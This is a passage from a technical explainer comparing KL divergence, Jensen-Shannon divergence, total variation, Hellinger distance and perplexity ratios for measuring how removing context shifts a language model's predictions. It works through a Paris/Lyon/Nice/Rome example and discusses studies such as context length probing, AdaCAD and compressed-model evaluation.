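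A softmax output can't contain an exact zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. But as Pimentel and colleagues note, common ways of generating text reintroduce zeros. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Nucleus sampling does the same but keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9. At 0.9, the Paris model keeps Paris and Lyon on the full input but Paris and Rome after removal B. Lyon's probability is then zero under q, so forward KL is infinite, even though both trimmed distributions give Paris 78 per cent. Computing KL before trimming keeps it finite.

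Computers can also round a tiny probability to zero. The smallest positive number in the 16-bit format that many models use is about 0.00000006, so if a program stores probabilities in that format, a token whose logit is about 17 below the highest may get a probability of zero. Calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids this.

Very small probabilities can dominate the score even when they aren't zero. The next table repeats removal C with lower and lower probabilities for Nice, each time adding the probability taken from Nice to Paris.

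| Probability of Nice after removal | Probability of Paris after removal | Forward KL, nats | Reverse KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.7899 | 0.528 | 0.095 |
| 0.000001 | 0.789999 | 0.942 | 0.096 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.78999999 | 1.356 | 0.096 |
| 0 | 0.79 | infinite | 0.096 |

A user would not notice the difference between a probability of one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million, but forward KL more than doubles, because each further factor of ten adds 0.09 × 2.303 = 0.207 nats. These differences probably have little to do with the meaning of the removed text, since an oddly shortened input can also shift a low logit by a few units. Setting a small floor for every probability removes the infinite value, but the score then depends on the floor chosen. In the last row, a floor of 0.000001 gives about 0.94 and one of 0.00000001 gives about 1.36.

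Leaving out the unlikely tokens is not safe either. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) examines a version of KL that keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales both distributions to add up to one. This was meant to save memory while training a "lens", a component that turns a model's intermediate states into predictions. On GPT-2 Small, keeping 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes, while the KL at the final layer rose from 0.043 to 0.054. That trade-off may be acceptable, but the paper describes this as a different objective, not a more efficient way to compute full KL, because it ignores all the probability outside the chosen set. For removal C, keeping only the top two answers gives a forward KL of 0.001 instead of 0.528, because it drops Nice, which was third.

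### Forward KL as lost information

When averaged over texts, KL is exactly the information lost by removing some text, provided the model's probabilities are correct for whatever text it is given. Papers often describe KL this way, but the description is not exact for a single text or for a model whose probabilities are wrong.

Suppose the sentence deleted in removal A could have been one of two versions, equally likely given the rest of the passage. With the actual version, an ideal predictor gives p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01) for Paris, Lyon, Nice and Rome. With the other version, it gives (0.30, 0.40, 0.21, 0.09). Without the sentence, it should weight the two versions equally and give the average of their distributions, (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), which is the q from removal A.

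| | Entropy with the sentence | Entropy without it | Rise in entropy | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual version | 0.834 | 1.142 | 0.308 | 0.092 |
| Other version | 1.272 | 1.142 | −0.130 | 0.085 |
| Average | 1.053 | 1.142 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

The averages in the last two columns match. To see why they must, write forward KL as the average of −ln q(y) under p, minus the entropy of p. Averaging the first part over both versions of the sentence replaces the weights p with their average, which is q. The average of −ln q(y) under q is the entropy of q. So

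average forward KL = entropy of q − average entropy of p

This quantity is the conditional mutual information between the dropped text and the output, given the text that remains. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) equivalently describes it as the average extra loss from using the best predictor that sees only a summary of the context instead of the best one that sees all of it. Reverse KL lacks this property because its average does not reduce to a difference between these entropies.

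For a single passage, the equality can fail badly. In the first row, entropy rises by more than three times the forward KL. In the second row, it falls even though the dropped sentence was informative. Removal B has a forward KL of 0.569 but doesn't change the entropy. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) show in an appendix to *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* that for one context the correct starting point is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, not the entropy of the output without the context.

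*EntropyLong* (2025) uses the change in entropy to build training data. It places a candidate text before a document and keeps the text only if the model's entropy at an uncertain position falls by a large enough fraction. This suits a search for text that reduces uncertainty, but as a general measure of influence it would miss any context that changed the model's predictions without changing their entropy.

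Du and colleagues defined a score from each side of the identity. A context's persuasion score is the forward KL from the model's answer distribution with the context to its distribution without it. A question's susceptibility is the average of this score over many contexts, which is the mutual information between context and answer. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) uses the same definition. Both papers add contexts to a question rather than remove them, but the comparison is the same.

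They tested the scores on six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The questions covered 122 topics, such as capitals, with 100 real or invented entities and 600 contexts for each topic. Since they couldn't sum over every possible answer, they used the distribution over the next token. For 95 to 100 per cent of open questions and 83 to 100 per cent of yes–no questions, depending on the model, contexts that named the entity in the question had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that didn't.

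A second check, on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, was less convincing. It compared contexts that led the model to give the answer they stated with contexts that left its original answer in place. The successful contexts had significantly higher scores for 59 per cent of open questions but only 34 per cent of yes–no questions. Some mismatch is to be expected because the measure doesn't track a particular answer, so a context can change the distribution a lot without producing the answer it states.

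### Why a trained model can depart from the ideal

The identity holds only if q is the average of p over everything the removed text might have been. *Explaining by Removing* shows that this condition alone is enough to draw conclusions about the model's own output, even if the model is inaccurate. Measuring how much the removed text reveals about the correct answer also requires the model to be optimal. Du and colleagues meet the averaging condition by defining the distribution without a context as an average over possible contexts.

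Ordinary removal doesn't meet this condition. When a researcher deletes text and runs the model again, q is whatever the model produces for the shortened input. If a deleted word was completely predictable from the rest, it carried no information, and an ideal predictor would have a KL of zero. A real model's output may still change because the grammar is broken, which makes the KL positive. Averaging over likely replacements, as input marginalisation does, comes closer to the condition. However, *Explaining by Removing* warns that with this kind of averaging, a feature the model doesn't use can appear important because it is statistically related to features the model does use.

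A trained model makes errors even when the input looks normal. In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) split a model's loss at a given context length into two parts. The first is the loss that the best possible predictor would still have, which falls as the context grows. The second is the trained model's distance from that predictor, which they argue rises with length because longer contexts are harder to learn. Adding context can therefore increase a trained model's total loss, although it could never increase an ideal predictor's.

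They found this when they trained small models with GPT-2's architecture on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text. Each amount of training data had a best context length, beyond which even relevant context raised the loss on new text, and this length grew with the amount of data. Most of the Qwen3 models they tested also had a best context length on three tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark. In such cases, removing distant text improves the predictions, but forward KL is still positive, as it is for any change in the predictions.

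The gap between real models and an ideal predictor probably depends on the kind of removal. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) notes that for an ideal predictor, the average surprisal of real text at a given context length equals the entropy of the next token given that context. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) makes the corresponding check on language models by comparing the surprisal of the actual tokens with the entropy of the model's predictions, for contexts from sixteen tokens to about a hundred kilobytes of text.

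The actual surprisal was 0 to 4 per cent higher than the entropy at every length. Over the same range of lengths, the entropy fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token on books and by 1.4 to 1.5 on scientific documents. This is good evidence that, on average, truncating ordinary text affects the model roughly as it would affect an ideal predictor. That may not hold for a single passage, or when sentences are deleted from the middle of a text.

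### Context length probing

An early study to apply forward KL systematically to language models is the one by Cífka and Liutkus, who removed text by truncation. They take the prediction with the longest context as p and the prediction with only the last c tokens as q:

D(c) = KL(prediction with the longest context ‖ prediction with the last c tokens)

They describe D(c) as the amount of information lost by using the shorter context. They preferred it to the loss on the document's actual next token, which can stay the same when the probabilities of other tokens change. For example, if a document continues with "sofa" and a shorter context moves probability from "chair" to "giraffe", the loss on "sofa" might not change.

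From these values Cífka and Liutkus derive an importance score for each earlier token. They lengthen the context by one token and record how much the divergence falls:

score of the token c places back = D(c − 1) − D(c)

If the divergence is 0.50 nats with nine tokens of context and 0.20 with ten, the tenth token back scores 0.30. A negative score means that adding the token moved the prediction further from the one with the longest context. Because each step starts where the previous one ended, the scores of every token in the longest context except the last add up to D(1), the divergence when the model sees only the last token.

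They applied the method to GPT-2 (117 million and 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6.1 billion). They used the validation part of LinES, an English collection of eight documents totalling 20,672 tokens, including fiction, a software manual and proceedings of the European Parliament.

Most of the improvement in the models' loss came between 8 and 256 tokens of context. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's loss levelled off at around 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest category to predict from a short context, but their loss kept falling as the context grew, and beyond 162 tokens they were easier to predict than common nouns. This may be because a name is hard to guess until it has appeared once.

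Divergence at single positions usually changed gradually, with a few large drops. In the passage about the owl, some of the largest drops before "birds" came when "owl" and "swoop" entered the context. Across the documents, the average size of a token's score fell with distance, roughly following a power law. Distant tokens mattered less to the larger models than to the smallest one. Names were the most informative kind of context word, though less so for the smallest model.

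The decline with distance is easy to overinterpret, because a distant sentence gets a low score if a nearer one repeats it. The scores at each position were also scaled to add up to one before averaging, so a position where context hardly mattered counts as much as one where it was decisive. The paper also cautions that long-range connections may be essential for writing long texts even if they have little effect on average loss.

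The paper also lists more practical limits. It used only eight documents, three models and one language. The method runs the model once for every token in a document, and the whole project took 318 core-days of computing, including discarded runs. Moving the window several tokens at a time takes less computing, but each score then covers a block of tokens instead of one. To explain text that the model itself generated, the paper suggests replacing KL with a score that depends on the generated token, such as its surprisal.

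### Later uses of the same comparison

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since repeated the comparison between full and truncated contexts with larger models in *Short-Context Dominance*. They looked for the shortest context with which the model still ranks the correct next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up's. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and simulated truncation by blocking attention, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. For documents of up to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80 per cent of the sampled positions needed at most the last 96 tokens. This agrees with the earlier result on much smaller models, but the sample contained only positions where the model was right and confident with the full context, which may favour easy tokens.

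When they compared whole distributions instead, the models needed more context. Under their stricter threshold, many positions in the shorter documents needed either very little context or nearly all of it. For this test they replaced KL with the Jensen-Shannon distance because it is a true distance. Forward KL would also have been infinite in many of their comparisons, since they applied top-k and nucleus sampling first.

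Psycholinguists have used this comparison to study reading. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) defines the value of remembering an earlier word as the forward KL between two predictions of the rest of the text, one made with that word and one without it.

Other researchers have applied KL divergence to the written reasoning that many recent models produce before an answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) blocks all attention to one sentence of the reasoning and measures the KL between the token distributions in a later sentence with and without the blocking. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges that the blocking effectively makes the model process information unlike anything in its training, so part of the KL may come from the intervention itself.

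*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises a different objection, that KL measures how the distributions change at the position of the later sentence rather than how the removal affects the sentence the model wrote there. A removal could make an alternative wording far less likely and produce a high KL while leaving the written sentence as likely as before. Cífka and Liutkus, who were studying text written by people, used KL because it includes the other possible wordings. Those wordings may be irrelevant to someone asking where a particular step in a model's reasoning came from.

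## What does Jensen-Shannon divergence change?

Forward and reverse KL can give very different values for the same removal, and both can be infinite. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids these problems by comparing p and q with their average instead of with each other. In the form that Jianhua Lin published in 1991, the average distribution is

m(y) = [p(y) + q(y)]/2

and the divergence is the mean of two KL values:

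JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

For removal A, m gives Paris a probability of (0.70 + 0.50)/2 = 0.60. The full calculation is:

| Answer | p | q | m | p × ln(p/m) | q × ln(q/m) | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.1079 | −0.0912 | 0.0084 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.0446 | 0.0547 | 0.0050 |
| Nice | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.0259 | 0.0335 | 0.0038 |
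| Rome | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.0110 | 0.0255 | 0.0073 |

The last column adds up to 0.02447 nats. Its entries can't be negative for any p and q, so each outcome has a share of the total. This isn't true of KL, whose terms can be negative. Paris accounts for 34 per cent of the JSD for removal A, and Nice accounts for 96 per cent for removal C.

| | Removal A | Removal B | Removal C |
|---|---|---|---|
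| Forward KL, nats | 0.092 | 0.569 | 0.528 |
| Reverse KL, nats | 0.110 | 0.569 | 0.095 |
| JSD, nats | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.032 |
| JSD, bits | 0.035 | 0.152 | 0.046 |
| Square root of JSD (in nats) | 0.156 | 0.325 | 0.179 |

C's score is almost the same as B's under forward KL but much closer to A's under JSD, because the probability of Nice falling almost to zero has a limited effect on JSD.

### Why JSD is symmetric and never exceeds one bit

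Exchanging p and q leaves m as it was and only swaps the two KL terms, so JSD has no direction.

JSD has an upper limit because it compares p and q with their average, m. Since m(y) includes half of p(y), the ratio p(y)/m(y) can't exceed 2, and its logarithm can't exceed ln 2. KL(p‖m) is an average of these logarithms, so it can't exceed ln 2 either. The same limit applies to KL(q‖m), and therefore to JSD, which can't exceed 0.693 nats, or one bit. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) shows that JSD reaches this limit only when p and q have no outcome in common.

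JSD therefore stays finite when a token's probability is zero. If removal C had cut the probability of Nice to exactly zero, JSD would have risen only from 0.0322 to 0.0326. For removal B after nucleus sampling, where forward KL is infinite, JSD is 0.154 nats.

*Sparse Text Generation* (Martins, Marinho and Martins, 2020) describes a way to interpret JSD. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, runs the model on the full input for heads or the reduced input for tails, and samples one answer. JSD is the amount of information, on average, that this answer gives about the result of the toss. It would be one bit if the answer always identified the result. Removal A scores 0.035 bits, so a single answer gives very little information about whether the input included the removed text.

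JSD's fixed upper limit of 0.693 nats is useful for comparing scores across tasks. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) gives this as the reason for using JSD when switching off parts of a network, since KL has no upper limit. But the highest score a removal can reach depends on p. A two-class model that starts at 0.50 for each class can't score above 0.216 nats, even if the removal makes it completely certain. In the Paris example the limit is 0.665. With tens of thousands of tokens the limit is always close to 0.693, so this matters mainly for classifiers with few labels.

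### The square root and the triangle inequality

JSD is not a true distance because it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.60 on the full input, 0.50 after one sentence is removed and 0.40 after a second is also removed. Each step has a JSD of about 0.0051, and the two steps sum to 0.0101. The JSD between the first and last outputs is 0.0201, so removing both sentences seems to have about twice the effect of the two steps added together.

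Taking square roots solves this. Each step is then 0.0711, and the two steps total 0.1423, slightly more than the 0.1419 from the direct comparison. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced a closely related distance.

Okamura's proof in *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) helps explain why the square root is the right choice. It uses the same kind of example, with two small steps, one on each side of 0.50. As the steps shrink, the JSD of one step approaches a quarter of the JSD of both together, so the two steps add up to only half the direct value. The square root turns the quarter into a half, so in the limit the two steps add up to the direct value. Okamura proves that no power above ½ gives a distance, and *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) proves that every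 positive power up to ½ does.

The square root of the divergence is useful when a researcher removes text in stages or clusters outputs, because it satisfies the triangle inequality, which some search and clustering algorithms use to skip comparisons. Taking the square root does not change the ranking of removals from a single input, but it changes averages over inputs, and papers differ in which version they report. Removal A scores 0.024 in nats, 0.035 in bits and 0.156 as the square root of the value in nats, so a published score needs both its unit and a note on whether it is a square root.

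### Small changes

For small changes, JSD is about a quarter of KL. To see this, write d(y) = q(y) − p(y). When every d(y) is small compared with p(y), expanding the logarithm gives

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σ d(y)²/p(y)

The average m lies halfway between p and q, so the difference between p and m is d(y)/2. When p and q are close, halving the difference divides the KL divergence by about four, so KL(p‖m) is about a quarter of KL(p‖q). KL(q‖m) is nearly the same, so the JSD, which is the mean of the two, is also about a quarter of KL(p‖q).

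For removal A, JSD is 0.265 times forward KL. If the same change in probabilities were a tenth as large, the ratio would be 0.257. When all the removals compared are this mild, forward KL and JSD give almost the same ranking, and only near-ties are likely to change places. Many removals of a single sentence from a long document are probably this mild.

The approximation holds only if each outcome's probability changes by a small proportion, not just a small absolute amount. Removal C moved only 0.09 of the total probability, but it cut the probability of Nice by a factor of 900, so JSD is only 0.06 times forward KL. The ratio is 0.19 for removal B.

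Triangular discrimination, a distance function in the data-analysis library *ELKI* (2019), is the sum of (p(y) − q(y))²/(p(y) + q(y)). A quarter of this sum approximates JSD, uses no logarithms and takes less computing. It gives 0.0238 for removal A, close to the exact JSD of 0.0245, but also 0.0238 for removal C, where JSD is 0.0322.

### What JSD leaves out

The ceiling that keeps JSD finite also makes it insensitive to differences between large changes. Suppose the model is certain of Paris on the full input. Forward KL is then the surprisal of Paris on the reduced input, and JSD, as Martins and colleagues show for distributions of this kind, also depends only on the probability that remains for Paris:

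| Probability of Paris after removal | Forward KL, nats | JSD, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.526 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.665 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.689 |

When the predicted token's probability after removal drops from 0.01 to 0.001, forward KL rises by 2.3 nats but JSD by only 0.024. JSD's small increase is reasonable if the question is whether the model still makes the same prediction, since at 0.01 it already doesn't. It is a disadvantage for finding out which of two essential sentences supplied more evidence.

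Like KL, JSD doesn't show whether the predicted class became more or less likely. Removal A lowered the probability of Paris by 0.20 and removal C raised it by 0.09, yet C has the higher score. Someone who used JSD to find which tokens led to the answer "Paris" would rank B first, C second and A last, even though A is the only removal that made Paris less likely.

Jensen-Shannon divergence also does not depend on which outcome is the correct answer. Removal B scores 0.105 whether the correct answer is Paris, whose probability it left unchanged, or Lyon, whose probability it reduced to almost zero. A signed score such as Δp can show how the correct answer's probability changed.

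### Total variation and Hellinger distance

Total variation distance, like JSD, has an upper limit. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 1, although some papers, including Okamura's, leave out the half and have a maximum of 2. For removal A, it is (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04)/2 = 0.20, the amount of probability that moved from one answer to others.

In the coin-toss game, the best possible guess after seeing one answer is right with probability (1 + 0.20)/2, or 60 per cent. Total variation also satisfies the triangle inequality without a square root. However, it gives very little weight to rare outcomes, however large the proportional change. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the score barely changes.

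Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(p, q) = √[½ Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))²]

Hellinger distance also ranges from 0 to 1 and satisfies the triangle inequality. For removal A it is 0.158, very close to the square root of JSD, 0.156. The two are close for small changes because squared Hellinger distance and JSD are then both approximately one eighth of the sum of d(y)²/p(y). Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, so it gives more weight than total variation to changes in small probabilities. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 becomes a rise from 0.10 to 0.22.

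### Personalisation from indirect cues

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, August 2026) shows how JSD behaves over a real vocabulary. The study tested whether language models change their film recommendations when a conversation hints at the user's race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. Yan, Wu and Le used GPT-4o to write pairs of five-turn conversations. One version contained a cue in every user turn, and the other had neutral phrases in the same places. Both ended with the same request for five films. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs for each of nine groups.

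They replaced the cues instead of deleting them, so the reduced input kept a normal conversational form. But the cue phrases also introduce their own topics, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison therefore can't separate a response to the user's apparent identity from a response to the topic.

They compared the distributions for the first token of the answer. They used JSD because the first part of a film title might be quite likely with the cues and almost impossible without them, which can make KL arbitrarily large. In the high-divergence examples they inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90 per cent of the JSD, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens. Those tokens were the beginnings of titles associated with the group, so a reader can look through them and see what changed. Weaker changes, which they didn't inspect in this way, may not be as easy to interpret.

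The main purpose of the JSD was to find the layers that carry the effect of the cues. For each layer, Yan and colleagues ran the model on the neutral conversation but inserted that layer's internal state from the cued conversation at the last token. They then calculated

effect = 1 − JSD(patched output, cued output)/(JSD(cued output, neutral output) + 0.005)

and limited the result to between 0 and 1. The 0.005 prevents division by a number close to zero. If the two original outputs have a JSD of 0.20 and inserting the layer's state reduces it to 0.05, the effect is 0.76. Before averaging, they discarded the 40 per cent of pairs with the lowest original JSD, where there was little difference to explain.

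This score is higher than the fraction of the distance that the output moved. Halving a small difference cuts its JSD to a quarter, so a layer that moves the output halfway scores about 0.75 instead of 0.5. The layers within one pair still rank in the same order.

The choice of measure made only a modest difference to the results. Replacing JSD with total variation or a symmetric version of KL left seven to nine of the top ten layers the same, whereas two random sets of ten from a 32-layer model would share about three. The size of the change in the model's internal state at these layers also correlated with the change in the recommended films, with a correlation of up to 0.87 for one model and group. This comparison is a useful check because the JSD covered only the first token of a five-film list.

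### AdaCAD

In AdaCAD, JSD is part of the method for generating text. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, wanted models to follow a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. They built on context-aware decoding, or CAD, which runs the model with and without the document at every step and exaggerates the difference:

new probability ∝ p(y) × [p(y)/q(y)]^α

Here p is the prediction with the document, q is the prediction without it, and α controls the strength of the adjustment. CAD uses a fixed α. AdaCAD sets α to the JSD between p and q, measured in bits, so the adjustment is strong only where the document changes the prediction a lot.

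Removal B, with the removed text as the document, shows how a fixed α can go wrong. The model prefers Paris with or without the document, but the document makes Lyon 20 times more likely. With α = 1, Lyon's probability rises to 0.83 and the answer changes to Lyon. With α set to the JSD in bits, 0.152, Paris stays ahead with 0.63 against 0.28 for Lyon.

Wang and colleagues tested this on six question-answering datasets with four models, Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). On average, AdaCAD was 14.21 percentage points more accurate than CAD with α = 1 and 2.41 points more accurate than ordinary decoding. The results differed greatly between datasets. These are the scores for the largest model:

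| Dataset | Ordinary decoding | CAD, α = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 44.13 | 34.05 | 45.43 |
| NQ-SWAP | 55.74 | 81.32 | 70.07 |
| TriviaQA | 90.20 | 54.60 | 88.80 |
| PopQA | 86.10 | 75.16 | 85.68 |
| HotpotQA | 56.11 | 40.86 | 55.00 |
| TabMWP | 66.70 | 48.60 | 67.10 |

In NQ-SWAP, every document contradicts the model's knowledge by design, and CAD scores highest by a wide margin. On the other five datasets, AdaCAD avoids most of the drop in scores that CAD causes, but hardly improves on ordinary decoding. Across the four models, the published scores on those five datasets average 60.7 for AdaCAD and 60.5 for ordinary decoding, so nearly all of AdaCAD's advantage over ordinary decoding comes from NQ-SWAP's artificial conflicts. AdaCAD's advantage over CAD is more general. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AdaCAD averaged 62.57 on the same five datasets, against 59.17 for CAD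 with α tuned separately for each dataset.

To check that JSD reflects conflict, Wang and colleagues took 500 questions and edited each document to agree with the answer that the largest model gave without the document. The highest JSD among each answer's tokens averaged 0.28 bits on these questions and 0.45 bits on NQ-SWAP. JSD was lower when the documents agreed with the model, as expected, but 0.28 is still far from zero. This may be partly because a document can change the wording of an answer or make the model more confident in it, and both raise JSD.

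The JSD was usually low at the start of a summary, perhaps because summaries open with generic phrases, so Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3 for longer texts. With this minimum, the largest model scored 85.07 for factual consistency on a set of dialogue summaries, compared with 76.66 for ordinary decoding and 83.93 for CAD with α = 0.5. Since the minimum is above the average peak for documents without conflict, some of that gain may come from the minimum and not from the JSD.

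A later method, *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025), replaces the JSD with several signals. According to *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), these are Rényi divergence (a relative of KL with adjustable sensitivity to unlikely tokens), the change in entropy when the document is added to the input, and whether the resulting distribution has a clear top prediction. Unlike JSD, the change in entropy shows whether the document makes the model more or less certain.

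## How is perplexity related to the change in class probability?

Perplexity comes from the evaluation of language models, where, as Pimentel and colleagues note, it is by far the most common score. For a single predicted class, a line of algebra converts between perplexity and Δp, even though perplexity, unlike Δp, has no upper limit and usually describes a whole text.

For one target y, meaning the token or label whose probability the researcher looks up, perplexity is the inverse of that probability:

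perplexity = exp(−ln p(y)) = 1/p(y)

The model gives Paris a probability of 0.70 on the full input, so the perplexity is 1.43. A model certain of the target has a perplexity of 1, the minimum, and a model that gives each of four answers a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. *Micro-Act* (2025), a paper on handling conflicts between documents and a model's own knowledge, therefore describes perplexity as an average branching factor, the number of equally likely options that would make the target just as hard to predict.

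For a text of N tokens, the surprisals come first and the exponential last:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it))

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4, because the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.25. Taking the ordinary mean of the three separate perplexities (2, 4 and 8) would wrongly give 4.67. The logarithm can use any base as long as the exponential uses the same one.

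In a removal experiment, the target text stays fixed and only the input before it changes. The average must exclude the removed tokens in both runs, or the two perplexities would describe different texts. *Micro-Act* also uses perplexity in another way, running GPT-2 on a document to measure its complexity. That score measures how predictable the document's own words are, not how the document affects an answer.

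### The perplexity ratio for a single class

The perplexity ratio is the perplexity on the reduced input divided by the perplexity on the full input. For the predicted class c,

ratio = [1/q(c)] / [1/p(c)] = p(c)/q(c)

Its logarithm is ln p(c) − ln q(c), the log-probability drop. This is also the rise in cross-entropy, since the cross-entropy of a single target is just its surprisal. To get back to Δp, replace q(c) with p(c)/ratio:

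Δp = p(c) − p(c)/ratio = p(c) × (1 − 1/ratio)

| | Removal A | Removal B | Removal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of Paris, full input | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Perplexity of Paris, reduced input | 2.00 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Perplexity ratio | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Rise in cross-entropy, nats | 0.336 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Δp | 0.20 | 0 | −0.09 |

For removal A, 0.70 × (1 − 1/1.40) is 0.20, which matches the drop in class probability. The class lost probability if the ratio is above 1 and gained some if it is below 1.

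The term in brackets, 1 − 1/ratio, is the share of the class's original probability that disappeared, 29 per cent for removal A. So the ratio measures a relative loss and Δp an absolute one, and the two can disagree badly across inputs with different starting probabilities:

| p(c) | q(c) | Δp | Share lost | Perplexity ratio | Perplexity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 10% | 1.11 | 0.11 |
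| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 91% | 11.00 | 90.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% | 2.00 | 500 |

The first two rows have the same Δp and the same log-odds drop of 2.50 nats, but their perplexity ratios are 1.11 and 11. The larger ratio does not mean that the second removal took away more evidence. When the class probability falls from 0.99 to 0.89, the probability that the answer is something else rises from 0.01 to 0.11, also a factor of 11. The perplexity ratio does not reflect this rise because it includes only the target's probability.

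The last column matters because some researchers subtract the two perplexities instead of dividing them. For a single target, the difference equals Δp/[p(c) × q(c)], which becomes very large when both probabilities are small. Halving a probability of 0.90 adds 1.11 to the perplexity, while halving one of 0.002 adds 500. A few very unlikely targets would therefore dominate an average over many inputs.

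### How the choice of target changes the result

Nothing in the formula requires the target to be the predicted class. Each answer in the Paris example has its own perplexity ratio:

| Target | p | Removal A | Removal B | Removal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.67 | 20.00 | 1.00 |
| Nice | 0.09 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 900 |
| Rome | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
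| Geometric mean, weighted by p | | 1.10 | 1.77 | 1.69 |

Suppose the researcher draws the target at random from p, so that it is Paris 70 per cent of the time, Lyon 20 per cent, and so on. The average of the log ratio is then

Σ p(y) × ln[p(y)/q(y)]

which is the definition of forward KL. The last row of the table is its exponential. For removal A, answers that follow p have a perplexity of 2.30 under p itself and 2.53 under q, and 2.53/2.30 is 1.10. Pimentel and colleagues express the same relation by calling perplexity an exponentiated KL multiplied by a constant. Here the constant is 2.30, the exponential of p's entropy.

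Forward KL is therefore the average log perplexity ratio when the targets are answers sampled from the model. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that averaging over a sample of such answers gives an unbiased estimate of forward KL, meaning that it is right on average. A small sample can still give an estimate that is far off. For removal C, nearly all of the KL comes from Nice, and there is a 39 per cent chance that Nice never comes up in ten draws. The estimate would then be zero or negative, while the true value is 0.528.

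If the target is always the model's top choice, only the Paris row counts, and the score is the drop in its log-probability. Averaging this score over more inputs doesn't give the KL divergence, because the less likely answers are never targets.

If the target is the correct answer, the result also depends on how well the model's probabilities match reality. Write r(y) for how often each answer is correct on inputs like this one. Then

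average log ratio = KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p)

This is how much further q is from the truth than p, and it is negative if the removal brought the model closer to the truth. Suppose the model is overconfident on the full input, and the correct frequencies are (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), the same as q after removal A. The first term is then zero and the second is the reverse KL, 0.110 nats, so the perplexity ratio is exp(−0.110), or about 0.90. Removal A therefore raises perplexity by 10 per cent when the targets are the model's own answers, but lowers it by 10 per cent when the targets are the correct answers.

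### Cancellation within a text

The perplexity of a text depends only on the product of its token probabilities, so gains on some tokens offset losses on others. Suppose a text has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 on the full input and 0.25 and 0.50 after a removal. The product is 0.125 and the perplexity 2.83 in both cases, so the perplexity ratio is 1. The average Δp is also zero. KL doesn't cancel. If one other token had the remaining probability at each position, forward KL would be 0.144 nats at the first position and 0.131 at the second.

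Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) made this argument about compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They studied techniques such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They compared two models on the same input, instead of one model on two inputs, so their p comes from the original model and their q from the compressed one. They separated capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics, such as KL divergence, which measure how much the compressed model's behaviour differs from the original's.

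A 4-bit version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model lost only 0.14 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but 6.49 per cent of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues found that changes can cancel out in perplexity too, and they recommend reporting KL divergence along with it. On Wikipedia text, the changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens were spread roughly evenly on either side of zero, so most of them didn't show up in the average.

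To show how far this could go, they added random noise to a Llama 2 model's log-probabilities:

| Standard deviation of noise | Perplexity | KL | Actual tokens that were the model's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 0.00 | 61.3% |
| 1 | 5.70 | 0.20 | 58.2% |
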